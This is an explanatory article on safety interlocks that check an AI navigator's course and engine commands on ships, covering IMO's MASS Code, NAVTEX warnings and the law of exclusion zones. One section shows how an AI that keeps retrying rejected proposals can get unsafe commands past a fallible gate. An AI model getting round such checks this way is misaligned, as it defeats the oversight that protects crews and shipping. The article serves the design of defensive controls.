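# Safety interlocks for AI-controlled ships: enforcing exclusion zones and engine limits

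## What is a safety interlock between an AI navigator and a ship?

A safety interlock is a mechanism that stops a machine from carrying out a command unless a stated condition holds. In a microwave oven, for example, a switch cuts the power when somebody opens the door. On a ship with an AI navigation system, the interlock sits between the AI and the rudder or engine. The AI proposes a route, course or speed, and the interlock, which is separate from the AI and much simpler, checks the proposal against fixed conditions before it takes effect.

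An interlock can keep a ship out of exclusion zones, which are areas that a ship must not or should not enter during a stated time, such as a firing range that an official radio warning has closed for the afternoon. It can also keep engine commands within limits that protect the machinery. Both uses matter more now that the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has a code for autonomous cargo ships. The code, called the MASS Code, has been in effect since 1 July 2026 but is not binding. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) explains that under the code the master, the person legally in command, remains responsible even when ashore.

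### From voyage plan to propeller

The voyage plan is at the top of a ship's chain of command. NOTMAR's *Voyage Planning for Vessels Intending to Navigate in Canada’s Northern Waters* says Canadian regulations require the master to prepare the plan before the ship sails. IRI, which runs the Marshall Islands ship registry, lists the components of voyage planning: gathering relevant information, planning the voyage from berth to berth, carrying out the plan and monitoring progress. Monitoring matters as much as the plan, and IMO's *Guidelines for voyage planning* call for it to be close and continuous.

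The plan contains a route, a list of positions (waypoints) joined by straight legs. The officer on watch or a track-keeping system takes the course and speed for the current leg from the route, and the chain then splits in two.

The autopilot receives the course, repeatedly compares the ordered heading with the compass, and calculates a rudder angle to correct any difference. That angle passes through the steering gear control system, which *Directive 2009/45/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) defines as the equipment that transmits orders from the bridge to the steering gear's power units. The steering gear then moves the rudder.

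The speed becomes an order for propeller revolutions, and the engine control system adjusts the fuel until the shaft turns at that rate. British regulations, in *Boilers and Machinery* (2020), require two independent means of passing such orders from the bridge. One must be an engine room telegraph, which displays both the order and the response at each end. An interlock for AI engine commands would add to existing safeguards, some of which are automatic. For example, the Iranian Classification Society's rules for mobile drilling units require bridge control of the propellers to include means of preventing engine overload, and they also require an emergency stopping device on the bridge.

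AI can enter this chain at any link. MarineLink's *Shipping Technology Launches ST Sailing Pro, Introducing Automatic Propulsion Control* describes a system for inland vessels that enters low in the chain, on both branches. The captain types in a destination and an arrival time, and the system continuously calculates the course and engine power and controls the rudder and propulsion under the captain's supervision. Other AI products are outside the chain. Computer Weekly's *Lloyds Register evaluates AI-based nautical navigation* describes Lloyd's Register's assessment of one of these, the Orca AI camera system, on a container ship. The system identifies objects and estimates their distance for the crew. It sends nothing to the rudder, so an interlock would have nothing to intercept.

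The interlock has to sit below the point where the AI enters the control chain, and its position in the chain determines what it can check. A check on the route can compare whole legs with the charted zones hours in advance. For road vehicles, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly checks high-level commands, testing, among other things, whether the vehicle will still be able to avoid restricted regions. But a route contains no shaft speeds or rudder angles. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) finds that guardrails without access to low-level control tend to intervene unnecessarily and cannot directly enforce limits on quantities such as torque. On a ship, this argues for checking zones at the route and again at the course order, and checking engine limits at the engine order.

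The two branches also interact. Suppose a zone begins 7 nautical miles ahead, is 2 miles deep, and closes to ships in 40 minutes. At 14 knots, a ship clears the far side after 39 minutes. If the AI slows it to 10 knots, which may be fine for the engine, the ship reaches the near edge after 42 minutes, when the zone is already closed. A zone interlock that checks only courses would miss this.

### The example ship

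One imaginary ship will serve for all the calculations. It is 150 m long and makes 14 knots, or 7.2 m/s, at 100 propeller revolutions a minute. Its speed is proportional to its revolutions, so that

v = 0.072 × n,

with v in metres per second and n in revolutions per minute. At 50 revolutions it makes 3.6 m/s. Real ships depart from this rule in wind and waves, but it is close enough for working examples.

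The ship just meets the turning and stopping limits in IMO's *Standards for ship manoeuvrability*, resolution MSC.137(76). These standards are recommendations for ships at least 100 m long and for chemical tankers and gas carriers of any length.

| Measure | IMO limit | Example ship |
|---|---|---|
| Advance: distance gained along the old course by the time the heading has changed 90°, rudder hard over | 4.5 lengths | 675 m |
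| Tactical diameter: sideways distance by the time the heading has changed 180° | 5 lengths | 750 m |
| Track reach: distance along the ship's path from the order "full astern" until it stops | 15 lengths | 2,250 m |

A government may relax the stopping limit for very large ships, up to 20 ship lengths. The limits apply to trials in calm conditions and deep, unrestricted water, with the ship fully loaded and on a steady approach at test speed, which is 14 knots for the example ship. Shallow water or a strong wind can change all of these figures, so an interlock that used them without a margin would allow too little room.

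Even so, they show why the interlock has to look ahead. If a wide zone lies across the bow and the check reacts only at 500 m, the ship will enter it, because the tightest turn needs 675 m. Stopping needs 2,250 m and, with even deceleration from 7.2 m/s, would take 2 × 2,250 / 7.2 = 625 seconds. The ship also keeps turning for a while after the rudder is reversed. In IMO's zig-zag test with 10° of rudder, a ship of this length and speed may swing another 15.4° after the reversal and still pass.

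### Where the proposals come from

Route optimisers are the most familiar source of commands to the ship. They search for the route and speed that use the least fuel or time in the expected weather. *Estimation and Optimization of Ship Fuel Consumption in Maritime* (2026) reviews this field. But an optimiser may not account for where the ship is allowed to go. *JaxNaviSim* (Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues, 2026) mentions a fuel-saving routing policy for the Indian Ocean that was not trained to avoid closed areas, because its training environment contained no land, traffic lanes or anchorages.

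A second source is reinforcement learning, in which a program, called a policy, improves by trial and error in a simulator that gives rewards and penalties. *Sim2Sea* (Cui, Zeng et al., 2026) trained a policy that picks one of eighteen heading changes at each step, while ordinary lower-level controllers do the steering. The policy later guided a real 17-ton vessel in congested water.

Vision and language models are the newest kind of AI navigator. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) tests a vision-language model that picks an emergency manoeuvre from up to fifteen short numbered paths drawn on a camera image. Such a model can recognise a diver's flag or a burning boat, which ordinary collision-avoidance software does not interpret. However, *World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms* (Buchholz and Carlucho,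 2026) points out that language models cannot judge how long a command should run, or whether it will make the vessel drift into an obstacle.

### Alarms, penalties and approvals

Several other devices on a ship look like interlocks but do a different job. Alarms are one example, and bridges have enough of them that the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) gives bridge alarm management its own chapter in *Rec. 95* (2022). An alarm only warns, so the ship carries on as before until somebody responds. Christensen and colleagues cite early experiments on highly automated inland vessels, where people can be expected to need more than 20 seconds to take control, and survey results for merchant ships, where it can take minutes. The example ship covers 144 m in 20 seconds and about 1,300 m in three minutes.

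A cost term is a penalty inside the planner. Christensen and colleagues describe a common family of collision-avoidance programs that simulate a set of courses and speeds and score each one by a blend of collision risk, breaches of the collision regulations and manoeuvring effort. Blending these factors allows trade-offs between them. For example, using invented figures, a planner might treat entry into a zone as equal to 2 tonnes of fuel. If the detour burns 3 tonnes, the planner will go straight through the zone, as designed. A bigger penalty makes this rarer, but an interlock rules it out, provided its own data are right, because it does not weigh the condition against anything else.

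Sim2Sea uses both approaches. Its reward function penalises collisions, and an "action mask" removes headings that look unsafe before the policy chooses one. The mask is closer to an interlock, but it is part of the same decision network, so it lacks the separateness that the definition requires.

Unlike an interlock, a person can also consider things that nobody wrote into a condition, which makes human approval the right tool for a new voyage plan. It does not work well for individual commands. The policies that Pham and colleagues tested issue a command every ten seconds, or 360 an hour, and an officer who had to approve each one would soon approve them without checking.

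### What the interlock does with a proposal

There are four possible outcomes. Suppose the ship is steering 080°, a little north of east, and an exclusion zone lies to the south-east. The interlock calculates that any course to the right of 088° would enter the zone.

- The AI proposes 085°. The interlock passes it unchanged.
- The AI proposes 095°. The interlock changes it to 088°, the nearest course that stays clear. An interlock that computes the smallest safe change in this way is a safety filter.
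- The AI proposes 095°, and the interlock has no means of correcting it. It rejects the proposal and keeps the last safe command, 080°.
- A new warning extends the zone across the ship's bow, and 080° is no longer safe either. The interlock starts a fallback, a manoeuvre that somebody worked out beforehand.

If the interlock keeps the last safe command, it must go on checking that command as well as new ones, because a course that was safe when the AI proposed it may run into an obstacle ten minutes and 4.3 km later. If the old command fails that check, the interlock needs a fallback. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues that, for machines in general, switching away from an unsafe controller requires a backup and a condition for the switch, and that an alarm alone does not provide them.

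The right backup depends heavily on the ship. In Christensen and colleagues' system, a small research craft with thrusters, moving at 1 knot in a sheltered harbour, holds its position if the model times out, returns an unreadable answer or has no acceptable path to choose from. The example ship needs over 2 km to stop, and then drifts with hardly any steering. Christensen and colleagues warn that stopping to wait for a human is not always possible and can make matters worse.

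### Why the check should be separate

Nobody can test a learned policy in every situation it will meet, and its developers may replace it every few months. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) explains the advantage of a separate gate: the safety argument is about the gate, so developers can change the AI behind it without repeating the argument. The paper also proves when this works: the AI must have no other path to the actuators, the fallback must be sound, and the gate must be right about the whole set of commands it would allow, rather than about each proposal separately.

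That last requirement is easy to overlook. Take a gate that wrongly passes 5% of unsafe proposals, and an AI that simply tries again after each rejection. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n unsafe proposals gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ,

which is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. The AI needs no bad intent for this, only persistence. The remedy is to compute the permitted commands first (every course up to 088°, say) without reference to the proposal, and then to admit only what falls inside. Retrying gains nothing against a fixed set. If the computation is plain geometry with no random element, the statistical risk that remains lies in the estimate of where the ship is and how it is moving.

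Some evidence suggests that a check of this general kind helps at sea. Pham and colleagues tested learned policies in recorded traffic from the Singapore Strait. The policies reached most destinations but collided in 20–45% of runs. Adding a safety layer that forecasts nearby ships' movements over a short horizon and refines the policy's actions cut this to 1–3%. The absolute rates may differ in real traffic, because ships that replay a recorded track cannot give way as a real crew would. The drop is still large, but no shipowner could accept the remaining collision rate, so the layer reduces risk but does not guarantee safety.

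A safety check that runs as separate software can still fail along with the planner if both depend on the same evidence. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that a filter which shares the planner's corrupted camera stream or map can reproduce the planner's mistake. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that the checker also needs valid constraints and has to finish in time. Christensen and colleagues' proof of concept has the shared-evidence problem because the program that removes paths not on water and the model that picks among the rest both work from one camera image.

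### What the extra layer can cost

Each added layer can fail, and it can also do harm while working correctly. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compared two protections for small drones with unreliable satellite positions. One constrained the learned policy's actions, as an interlock does, and brought no measurable safety improvement. The other gave the policy a worst-case version of its surroundings without constraining its actions, and cut near midair collisions by 90%. According to the paper, the action filter didn't help because it checked only one step ahead and so discarded avoidance manoeuvres that the policy had learned to spread over many steps.

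This objection is valid against crude interlocks but weaker against those that look further ahead. The *JaxNaviSim* layer looks further ahead and had much better results, though drones and ships differ too much for a firm comparison. The drone paper's alternative also gives up the purpose of an interlock, which is to block bad commands. A policy can still issue them even when it has better information.

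Wan and colleagues identify a limit that a better-designed gate cannot remove. Suppose two situations produce identical sensor readings, but the ship is just outside a zone in one and 100 m further along in the other, where the same course is unsafe. A gate that admits the course 90% of the time in the safe situation must also admit it 90% of the time in the unsafe one, because it cannot tell them apart. Only better sensing avoids the choice between blocking good proposals and passing bad ones.

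On a ship, blocking a good proposal can be dangerous. For example, the AI may propose a hard turn to starboard to avoid a collision when a closed firing range lies on that side. Spending two minutes inside the range may be much less risky than hitting the other ship. Engine protection raises the same problem, which regulators had recognized by 1999. A draft from that year for the international convention on safety at sea, reproduced by the Nippon Foundation, would have required automated propulsion systems to warn the officer on watch of an imminent shutdown early enough to use the remaining power. An interlock therefore needs an override that lets a person set the limit aside, and its designers have to decide in advance which dangers justify overriding which limits.

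## What do international rules require of an AI navigation system?

The main international text on these design decisions is the MASS Code, which IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted in May 2026. The code, Annex 16 to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), calls for independent layers of protection, though it does not require an interlock by name. Several of its provisions affect what an interlock may do without the master's approval.

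### Which ships, and with what force

The code covers cargo ships that fall under SOLAS, the international convention on safety at sea, and have systems for autonomous or remote operation. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) gives the lower size limit as 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume. The example ship would be well above this limit. The committee also invited governments to apply the code to smaller ships as far as practicable. The code does not cover warships, government ships on non-commercial service or high-speed cargo craft.

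A ship can be a MASS with a full crew on board, because IMO applies the code to each autonomous or remotely operated function, even where people on board handle all the others. "Autonomous" equipment determines control actions without human intervention, and "control action" includes gathering and analysing information as well as acting on it. Read literally, these definitions might cover a camera system that only informs the crew. In practice, the flag state (the government that registers the ship) decides whether the code applies, because it applies only where that government considers other rules impracticable or insufficient.

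The code is not yet binding, so its provisions are worded as recommendations, using "should". A flag state can still give the provisions practical force by issuing the code's safety certificate only to ships that comply. SOLAS and the collision regulations (COLREG) bind autonomous ships as they do any other ship.

IMO plans to develop a mandatory version of the MASS Code in 2028, together with a new SOLAS chapter, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Before that, IMO will collect and analyse data on how the voluntary code works, in what it calls an experience-building phase. Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code* reports that the May session drafted a framework for this phase and named six other IMO bodies to support work on the mandatory code. The committee is due to continue work on the framework at its 112th session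 in December 2026, and the U.S. Coast Guard expects it to complete the framework then. A ship delivered in 2027 would be about five years old when the mandatory code takes effect, so an owner who installs an interlock now may have to justify it again under different wording.

### The interlock as an independent layer

The code is goal-based, meaning it describes results and mostly leaves the means to the designer. Part II contains principles for every MASS. Part III sets goals for particular functions, such as navigation, often with a list of "expected performances" that a design can meet to show it reaches the goal. A flag state can agree to waive chapters of Part III that do not suit the ship.

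Paragraph 7.9, in Part II, comes closest to calling for an interlock. It states that protective measures should consist mainly of independent mitigation layers, with the number of layers proportional to the risk. Designers should consider both single failures and foreseeable events that affect several systems at once.

An interlock that relies on the same data as the AI may not fit this description. If both take the ship's position from the same satellite receiver, for example, a false signal would give both the wrong position, so together they provide only one layer of protection against it. The code does not define "independent", so the designer and the flag state must decide how much the two may share.

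The IMO code calls for a system that continuously assesses the ship's stability, and for an independent function or a human to supervise that system continuously and detect its failures. The navigation chapter has no equivalent provision, so a designer who wants credit for a rudder interlock has to argue for it through the risk assessment.

The definitions allow for an interlock. An "agent" can be a person or software, and it can perform control actions or supervise them. The ship's documents should identify which agent supervises each autonomous function, and the record attached to the safety certificate has a column for this. The interlock could be listed there as the supervisor of route execution.

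Chapter 10 calls for software to be transparent and explainable in all its decision-making, a standard that will be hard to meet with a neural network. An interlock could also help with this. It can record the AI's proposed course of 095°, the limit of 088° and the course it passed on, though not why the AI proposed 095°. The ship should keep such data for at least 30 days. At one command every ten seconds, that makes 259,200 entries, which any modern computer can easily store.

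### The operational envelope and the fallback state

The operational envelope describes what the whole ship can do safely, including its area of operation, its weather and traffic limits, and how tasks are divided between people and machines. Each autonomous system also has its own operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it works as intended, and should be able to detect when it has left that range.

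IMO calls it a degraded state when a system has left its domain but the ship is still inside its envelope. Suppose the example ship's interlock stops getting new warnings because its radio receiver fails. If an officer on the bridge can get the warnings another way and plot them by hand, the ship is degraded but can carry on. If nobody is on board and there is no other source of warnings, the ship has probably left its envelope and should enter a fallback state.

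The designer has to define the fallback state in advance, along with the steps for entering it, staying in it safely and recovering from it. Being in that state should not create an intolerable risk. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time. If so, the record attached to the certificate should give the order in which they apply. If the ship cannot stay within any of them, its contingency plans apply.

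Most of what an interlock does, such as replacing 095° with 088°, is part of normal operation and does not involve a fallback state in this legal sense. A prepared turn away from a new zone need not count as a fallback state either, as long as the envelope allows such turns.

If the fallback state is "stopped", the interlock has to act while the ship still has enough water ahead to stop. An anchor may then hold the ship if the water is shallow enough, and the code calls for anchoring gear that works autonomously or remotely in fallback states.

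Exclusion zones are hard to write into an envelope because the flag state approves the envelope long before anyone knows when particular firing ranges will be closed to ships. The designer could include a general limit, for example that the ship stays out of any area closed by a warning. But a new warning that covers the ship's present position would then put the ship outside its envelope, even though the area was open when the ship entered. If the only fallback state is "stopped", the ship will stop inside the firing range, so it needs a fallback response that takes it out of the zone by a safe route.

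### Data, safe limits and the override

Chapter 16 of the code, on navigation, calls for all data that the autonomous navigation system uses to be machine-readable. This provision applies to the ship, not to the authorities that broadcast warnings. A NAVTEX message is plain text, which a computer can store and display without being able to draw the area it describes. The code does not specify whether such text counts as machine-readable.

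The VDES radio standards from the same session may eventually help ships confirm who sent a message. VDES carries digital data between ships and the shore, and the equipment should be able to verify digital signatures. IMO expects the rules introducing VDES as an alternative to the present ship-tracking radio to enter into force on 1 January 2028.

Chapter 16 also covers avoiding collisions and groundings. Decisions to change course or speed should be timely and within "safe operating limits", which the code does not list. These could reasonably include the depth of the water, how far the ship may heel in a turn and what the engine can deliver. On that reading, engine limits matter for avoiding collisions as well as for protecting the machinery, and the AI should have access to them before it plans a manoeuvre.

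An avoiding action should also not lead to another situation with intolerable risk. The IMO defines intolerable risk as risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable, which gives a programmer little guidance. Under this wording, a ship may still take on some risk to escape a greater one. An interlock that keeps the ship out of a closed area regardless of traffic would be stricter than the code.

Under the rules, people should be able to override the autonomous navigation system from any location that can control navigation. The override should be simple and independent of the system it controls, and it should give people control immediately. A button on the AI's own touchscreen would not be independent, because it would stop working if the program froze.

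The section covers an override of the AI but does not mention a separate interlock below it. Suppose the master takes over with a lever whose orders still pass through the interlock, and turns towards a closed zone to avoid another ship. The interlock holds the rudder back, so the master does not really have control. If the lever bypasses the interlock, nothing stops a tired officer from steering into the zone. The text supports the bypass, since a device that changes steering commands is in effect part of the system the master is trying to override. Even when bypassed, the interlock could still sound an alarm.

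Immediate control is also of limited use to someone who has just sat down at the screen. Chapter 8 calls for crew and remote operators to have ample time and information to understand the situation before they take over. The interlock should therefore stay active until the person deliberately overrides it, and should not switch off merely because the AI has sent a request for help.

### Does a detour need the master's approval?

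Suppose the example ship is following an approved route due east when a new warning closes an area ahead. The interlock now blocks the planned course, so the ship has to go around the area.

Under paragraph 16.4.1.1, the navigation system should not be able to use a voyage plan, or any modification of it, until the master has approved it and verified that it is correct. Paragraph 16.4.4 is looser. The system should follow the planned route within predefined limits of allowable deviation, and if circumstances make a deviation from the plan necessary, it should alert the master, which is not the same as asking for permission.

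A detour arguably needs approval because it adds waypoints, possibly through water that nobody has checked for depth, and because "any modification" includes small and urgent changes. The counterargument is that the interlock changes commands but not the plan, since the approved route stays in the computer and the ship returns to it after passing the zone.

The allowable deviation is a sensible dividing line, because a ship that exceeds it is no longer carrying out the plan that the master approved and needs a new one.

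Suppose the plan lets the ship stray up to half a nautical mile (926 m) to either side of the route, and the closed area reaches 600 m north of the route. If the interlock keeps a 300 m margin from the closed area, the ship must move 900 m north, which is within the limit. If the margin is 500 m, the ship must move 1,100 m, and the master must approve. The code sets neither the margin nor the limit. A designer who picks the smaller margin also takes the decision away from the master, perhaps without noticing.

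Generous limits have the same effect. An owner who finds approvals a nuisance could allow 5 miles of deviation in every plan. The master would have approved the figure but could hardly have checked every path within it. The limit should be no wider than the water somebody has checked on the chart.

The wording leaves gaps. The rule on modifications applies to the autonomous navigation system, and a separate interlock is arguably not part of that system. A flag state is unlikely to accept this reading, because it would let a simple device do what the main system may not. The rule also appears only for systems that receive a plan from elsewhere. If the system develops its own plan, IMO calls for a form that lets the master approve the plan and for a means of modifying it, but does not repeat that unapproved changes should be impossible. It would be strange to give the more autonomous system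 more freedom, especially as the master is responsible either way.

The provisions on collisions and groundings let the system act to avoid other ships, fixed objects and shallow water. That would cover a warning about a new wreck, but not one about a firing range in deep, open water.

The code also does not cover the minutes between the alert and the master's answer. The figures below show how long the master of the example ship has before it is too late to stop or to turn away. They assume the ship is heading straight for a wide zone at 14 knots, with no safety margin.

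| Distance to the zone when the warning arrives | Time left to order a stop | Time left to order a turn |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nautical miles | 16 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 3 nautical miles | 8 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 1.5 nautical miles | 1 minute | 5 minutes |

The master has time to look at the chart and think at 5 miles, but at 1.5 miles a master who is busy with something else may miss the chance to stop. A master ashore may also be unreachable, because the data link to the shore can be down when the ship's own NAVTEX receiver picks up a warning.

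An interlock can comply with both paragraphs if it only blocks and does not reroute the ship. It closes the zone to the AI at once, which adds nothing to the plan. The AI then proposes a detour to the master. Meanwhile, the ship slows down or keeps to a course inside the approved limits. Halving the speed over the last 3 miles would give the master about 13 more minutes to answer. If the master doesn't answer in time, the ship carries out a fallback response the flag state has already accepted.

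For a range that closes often, the master can approve a route on each side of it before departure. Switching between the routes then does not change the plan, and the master has had a chance to verify both.

### Engines and machinery

Chapter 24, on machinery, has nine short provisions and no expected performances. It requires compliance with SOLAS, whose rules on engine automation already cover much of this subject, and adds provisions for ships without engineers on board. The machinery should detect malfunctions, support the predefined fallback states and tolerate the loss of the data link.

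One provision describes an interlock, though not for the AI's speed orders. Under it, measures should prevent the machinery from starting autonomously or remotely while someone on board is operating or servicing it.

The chapter sets no limits on revolutions, load or temperature. It focuses on availability, meaning that the machinery should keep working when the ship needs it, which can conflict with protecting the engine. If the example ship's fallback is to stop within 2,250 m, it needs full astern power. An automatic shutdown at that moment would save the engine but leave the ship unable to stop within that distance. IMO calls for the navigation system to coordinate with the ship's other systems and prevent conflicting commands, but does not say which command should prevail.

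### Who supplies the missing numbers

The code does not specify how far a ship should stay from an exclusion zone. Its navigation chapter includes a general expectation that the system will continuously monitor all information necessary for safe navigation, but no procedure for acting on radio warnings. It does not specify how soon a new warning should take effect, or what the system should do if a message arrives with half its coordinates missing.

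These omissions are largely deliberate. IMO wanted a technology-neutral code, and a margin that suits a 150 m cargo ship would not suit a small coaster. The company seeking approval proposes its own criteria, agrees them with the flag state and shows that the ship is as safe as a conventional one. The drawback is that two flag states can approve different margins for identical ships on the same route. If a ship changes flag, its safety certificate lapses and the new flag state has to be satisfied that the ship complies, so it might not accept an interlock that the previous flag state approved.

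The European Commission's draft *Union submission to the 111th session of the International Maritime Organization's Maritime* (2026) proposes, on behalf of the 27 EU member states and the Commission, that IMO develop performance standards for AI in navigational and communication equipment. According to the draft, the Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) framework will not provide sufficient procedures for assessing how reliable, robust and transparent such AI is. Without common standards, the bodies that certify equipment must either refuse AI products or approve them by inconsistent criteria.

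The proposed standards would apply only where a failure of the AI could endanger people, property or the environment. They would include requirements for the quality of training data, performance under foreseeable conditions and the crew's ability to understand and correct the system. Training data is a concern because, as the European Commission points out, an AI can be very reliable in the situations it learned from and still fail in extreme weather or with a degraded sensor. These standards would make bad proposals from the AI less frequent, but they would not replace an interlock.

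It is unclear what happened to the proposal. The Commission wrote it for the committee's May 2026 session, which had a submission deadline of 10 February, but the published document is dated 29 July, two months after the session closed. The key decisions that IMO announced in May do not include new standards for AI equipment.

If IMO takes up the idea, the new standards would probably cover only part of a zone interlock. The proposal's examples include AI that processes or prioritises safety messages in radio equipment, so a language model that reads NAVTEX warnings would probably have to meet the standards. A program that only compares the ship's position with a finished boundary would probably fall outside them, because it is closer to the traditional "if-then" software that the Commission contrasts with AI.

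## How does a navigational warning reach a ship, and what does it oblige the ship to do?

Official warnings reach ships through the World-Wide Navigational Warning Service, which IMO runs with the International Hydrographic Organization (IHO). The service mainly uses NAVTEX near the coast and satellite broadcasts further out. The MASS Code sets no deadline for acting on a new warning.

### Who sends the warnings

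The service divides the seas into 21 areas called NAVAREAs, and one country coordinates each. The United Kingdom coordinates NAVAREA I, around north-west Europe, and Pakistan coordinates NAVAREA IX, which includes the Persian Gulf. The coordinator gathers reports from navies, port authorities, oil companies and others, decides which of them matter to ships on long passages, and broadcasts those as NAVAREA warnings. National authorities issue coastal warnings for their own stretches of water.

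Local warnings are the level below these and cover harbours and their approaches. The joint guidance on the service does not apply to purely national services, and a port may announce a closed channel only by voice radio, perhaps only in the local language. An interlock that takes its zones only from NAVTEX and satellite messages will miss these warnings, so somebody has to enter them by hand.

### How NAVTEX works

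NAVTEX stations send plain text in English on 518 kHz, a medium-wave frequency with a range of about 250 to 400 nautical miles, depending on the transmitter. A second frequency, 490 kHz, carries messages in local languages. Transmission is slow, at about seven characters a second, because the signal runs at 100 bits a second, each character takes seven bits, and the station sends every character twice so that the receiver can correct errors.

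Because all the stations share one frequency, they take turns. IMO gives each station a letter from A to X and a ten-minute slot every four hours, and 24 slots of ten minutes fill the four hours exactly. Stations with the same letter are far enough apart not to disturb each other. One slot holds about 4,300 characters, which is one reason why warnings are so terse and why they list coordinates instead of including a chart. (The IHO has a newer digital format that carries the boundary as data, but NAVTEX cannot send it.)

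Each message starts with the letters ZCZC and a four-character code, and ends with NNNN. In the invented code KA42, K is the station, A is the type of message and 42 is its serial number. The officer can set the receiver to ignore some types, such as messages about pilot services. It has to accept four of them:

- A, navigational warnings
- B, weather warnings
- D, search and rescue information and piracy warnings
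- L, further navigational warnings

The officer can also deselect a station, and the receiver then drops even its type A messages. If nobody changes the selection as the ship moves along the coast, the receiver works normally but prints nothing about the water ahead. An interlock can guard against this by comparing the selected stations with the ship's position.

Serial numbers run from 01 to 99 for each message type at each station and then start again. Stations keep 00 for urgent messages, which the receiver always prints. For other messages, the receiver stores the code of any message received with errors in no more than 4% of its characters, and does not print repeats until it deletes the code after about three days. A 300-character warning can therefore lack 12 characters and still count as received. A latitude such as 26-15.5N has eight characters, so a whole coordinate could be missing,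 and the receiver would not print the error-free repeat four hours later. A human reader would see the gap and ask for the message again. An interlock needs to do the same or read every repeat.

### How a warning ends

Many warnings include a cancellation time, in a line such as "cancel this message 022100 UTC Feb". For the others, the coordinator sends a cancellation message that quotes the warning's number, for example NAVAREA IX 42/26. This number is different from the NAVTEX code, and a program that confuses the two could delete the wrong zone.

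A warning can still be in force after a ship stops receiving it. The ship may have sailed out of range, or six weeks may have passed and the information is now in the printed notices to mariners. The interlock should therefore keep the zone until it receives a cancellation or the stated time has passed. Coordinators also broadcast a list of the warnings still in force, normally once a week. If the list includes warning 42 and the ship has only 41 and 43, the interlock can alert the crew that 42 is missing.

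### How late a warning can be

The station broadcasts a routine message in its next scheduled slot. If the message has just missed a slot, the wait is almost four hours, and at 14 knots the example ship covers 4 × 14 = 56 nautical miles in that time. The average wait is two hours, or 28 miles. If static spoils the first reception, the ship may travel 112 miles before it receives the text.

Suppose station K transmits from 09:40 to 09:50. At 09:55 a navy submits a routine warning that closes a firing area from 12:00. The example ship is 30 miles from the edge and reaches it at about 12:04. The station does not send the warning until 13:40, by which time the ship has been inside for more than an hour and a half. No interlock could have prevented this, because the ship had not received the warning when it entered.

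Stations therefore send urgent messages sooner. The authority that issues a warning marks it as vital, important or routine. The station sends a vital message immediately, as long as this does not interfere with another transmission, and an important one when the frequency is next free. Waiting for one other station to finish its slot takes ten minutes, during which the ship travels 2.3 miles.

The guidance on the warning service recommends at least five days' notice of naval exercises, missile firings and space launches whenever possible. NAVTEX broadcasts every four hours, so five days allows about thirty broadcasts. The wait between broadcasts matters most for unplanned dangers, such as a new wreck or the start of a war.

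Beyond NAVTEX range, coordinators use a satellite service called Enhanced Group Call to address messages to a whole NAVAREA, or to a circle or rectangle on the chart. Each ship's terminal compares that area with its own position. Urgent messages go out at once and routine ones at fixed times, at least twice a day, so a ship that misses a routine broadcast may sail for 12 hours, or 168 miles at 14 knots, before the next one.

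Inmarsat and Iridium carry these broadcasts on separate networks, and a ship may have a terminal for only one of them. IMO addressed this on 21 May 2026 by adopting amendments to SOLAS. Under a new paragraph in chapter IV, each government undertakes to send safety information through all the recognised satellite services that operate in its area. In chapter V, the amended regulation 4, on navigational warnings, and regulation 5, on weather warnings, both refer to this duty. Governments must still promptly tell those concerned about any danger they learn of from a reliable source.

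The amendments are due to enter into force on 1 January 2028. They will fail only if more than a third of the SOLAS governments, or governments whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object before 1 July 2027. The amendments close a gap, but they apply only to satellite broadcasts, so the NAVTEX slots will remain four hours apart.

### What the ship has to do with it

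SOLAS obliges a ship at sea to keep a radio watch for safety broadcasts, and its master to plan the voyage with up-to-date charts and publications. A master who ignores a warning and hits the wreck it described will have difficulty defending that decision in court. But SOLAS does not oblige ships to stay out of every area that a warning describes. The warning is information, and any prohibition has to come from the law that applies to that part of the sea. Most of that law is in the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS).

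| Type of zone | Legal source | May a foreign ship enter? |
|---|---|---|
| Firing or rocket-debris area on the high seas | UNCLOS, Articles 87 and 89 | Yes, but discouraged |
| Safety zone round an offshore installation | UNCLOS, Article 60 | No |
| Suspension of innocent passage | UNCLOS, Article 25(3) | No, while it lasts |
| IMO area to be avoided | SOLAS, chapter V, regulation 10 | Yes, but discouraged, unless IMO has made the area mandatory |
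| Wartime zone | Customary law of naval warfare | Contested |

No state can claim sovereignty over the high seas, so none can close them to foreign ships. A state may fire missiles or let rocket stages fall there, provided it has due regard for others' freedom to sail. In practice, ships keep away if they can, and the range officer holds fire if they do not. British charts note that ships may cross firing practice areas at any time, and that firing takes place only when the area is clear. An interlock that bars a ship from such an area is therefore stricter than the law. That is a sensible default for an AI, but a poor reason to refuse a master who wants to cross.

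Safety zones around oil platforms and wind turbines are much stricter. A coastal state may set them up in its exclusive economic zone, which extends to 200 nautical miles from the coast, and all ships must respect them. A safety zone normally extends up to 500 m from the outer edge of the structure. That is less than the 675 m the example ship needs for its tightest turn, so the interlock has to act well outside the zone. A drilling rig's zone moves with it, and ships learn the new position from navigational warnings.

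Innocent passage is the right of foreign ships to cross another country's territorial sea, the belt up to 12 miles from the coast, as long as they do no harm to its peace, order or security. The coastal state may temporarily suspend this right in specified areas when its security requires it, including for weapons exercises. It may not discriminate between foreign ships, and the suspension takes effect only after the state has duly published it. An area closed for a missile test can therefore be binding 11 miles from the coast but only advisory at 13 miles. If one warning covers both, the interlock has a single zone that is partly binding and partly advisory.

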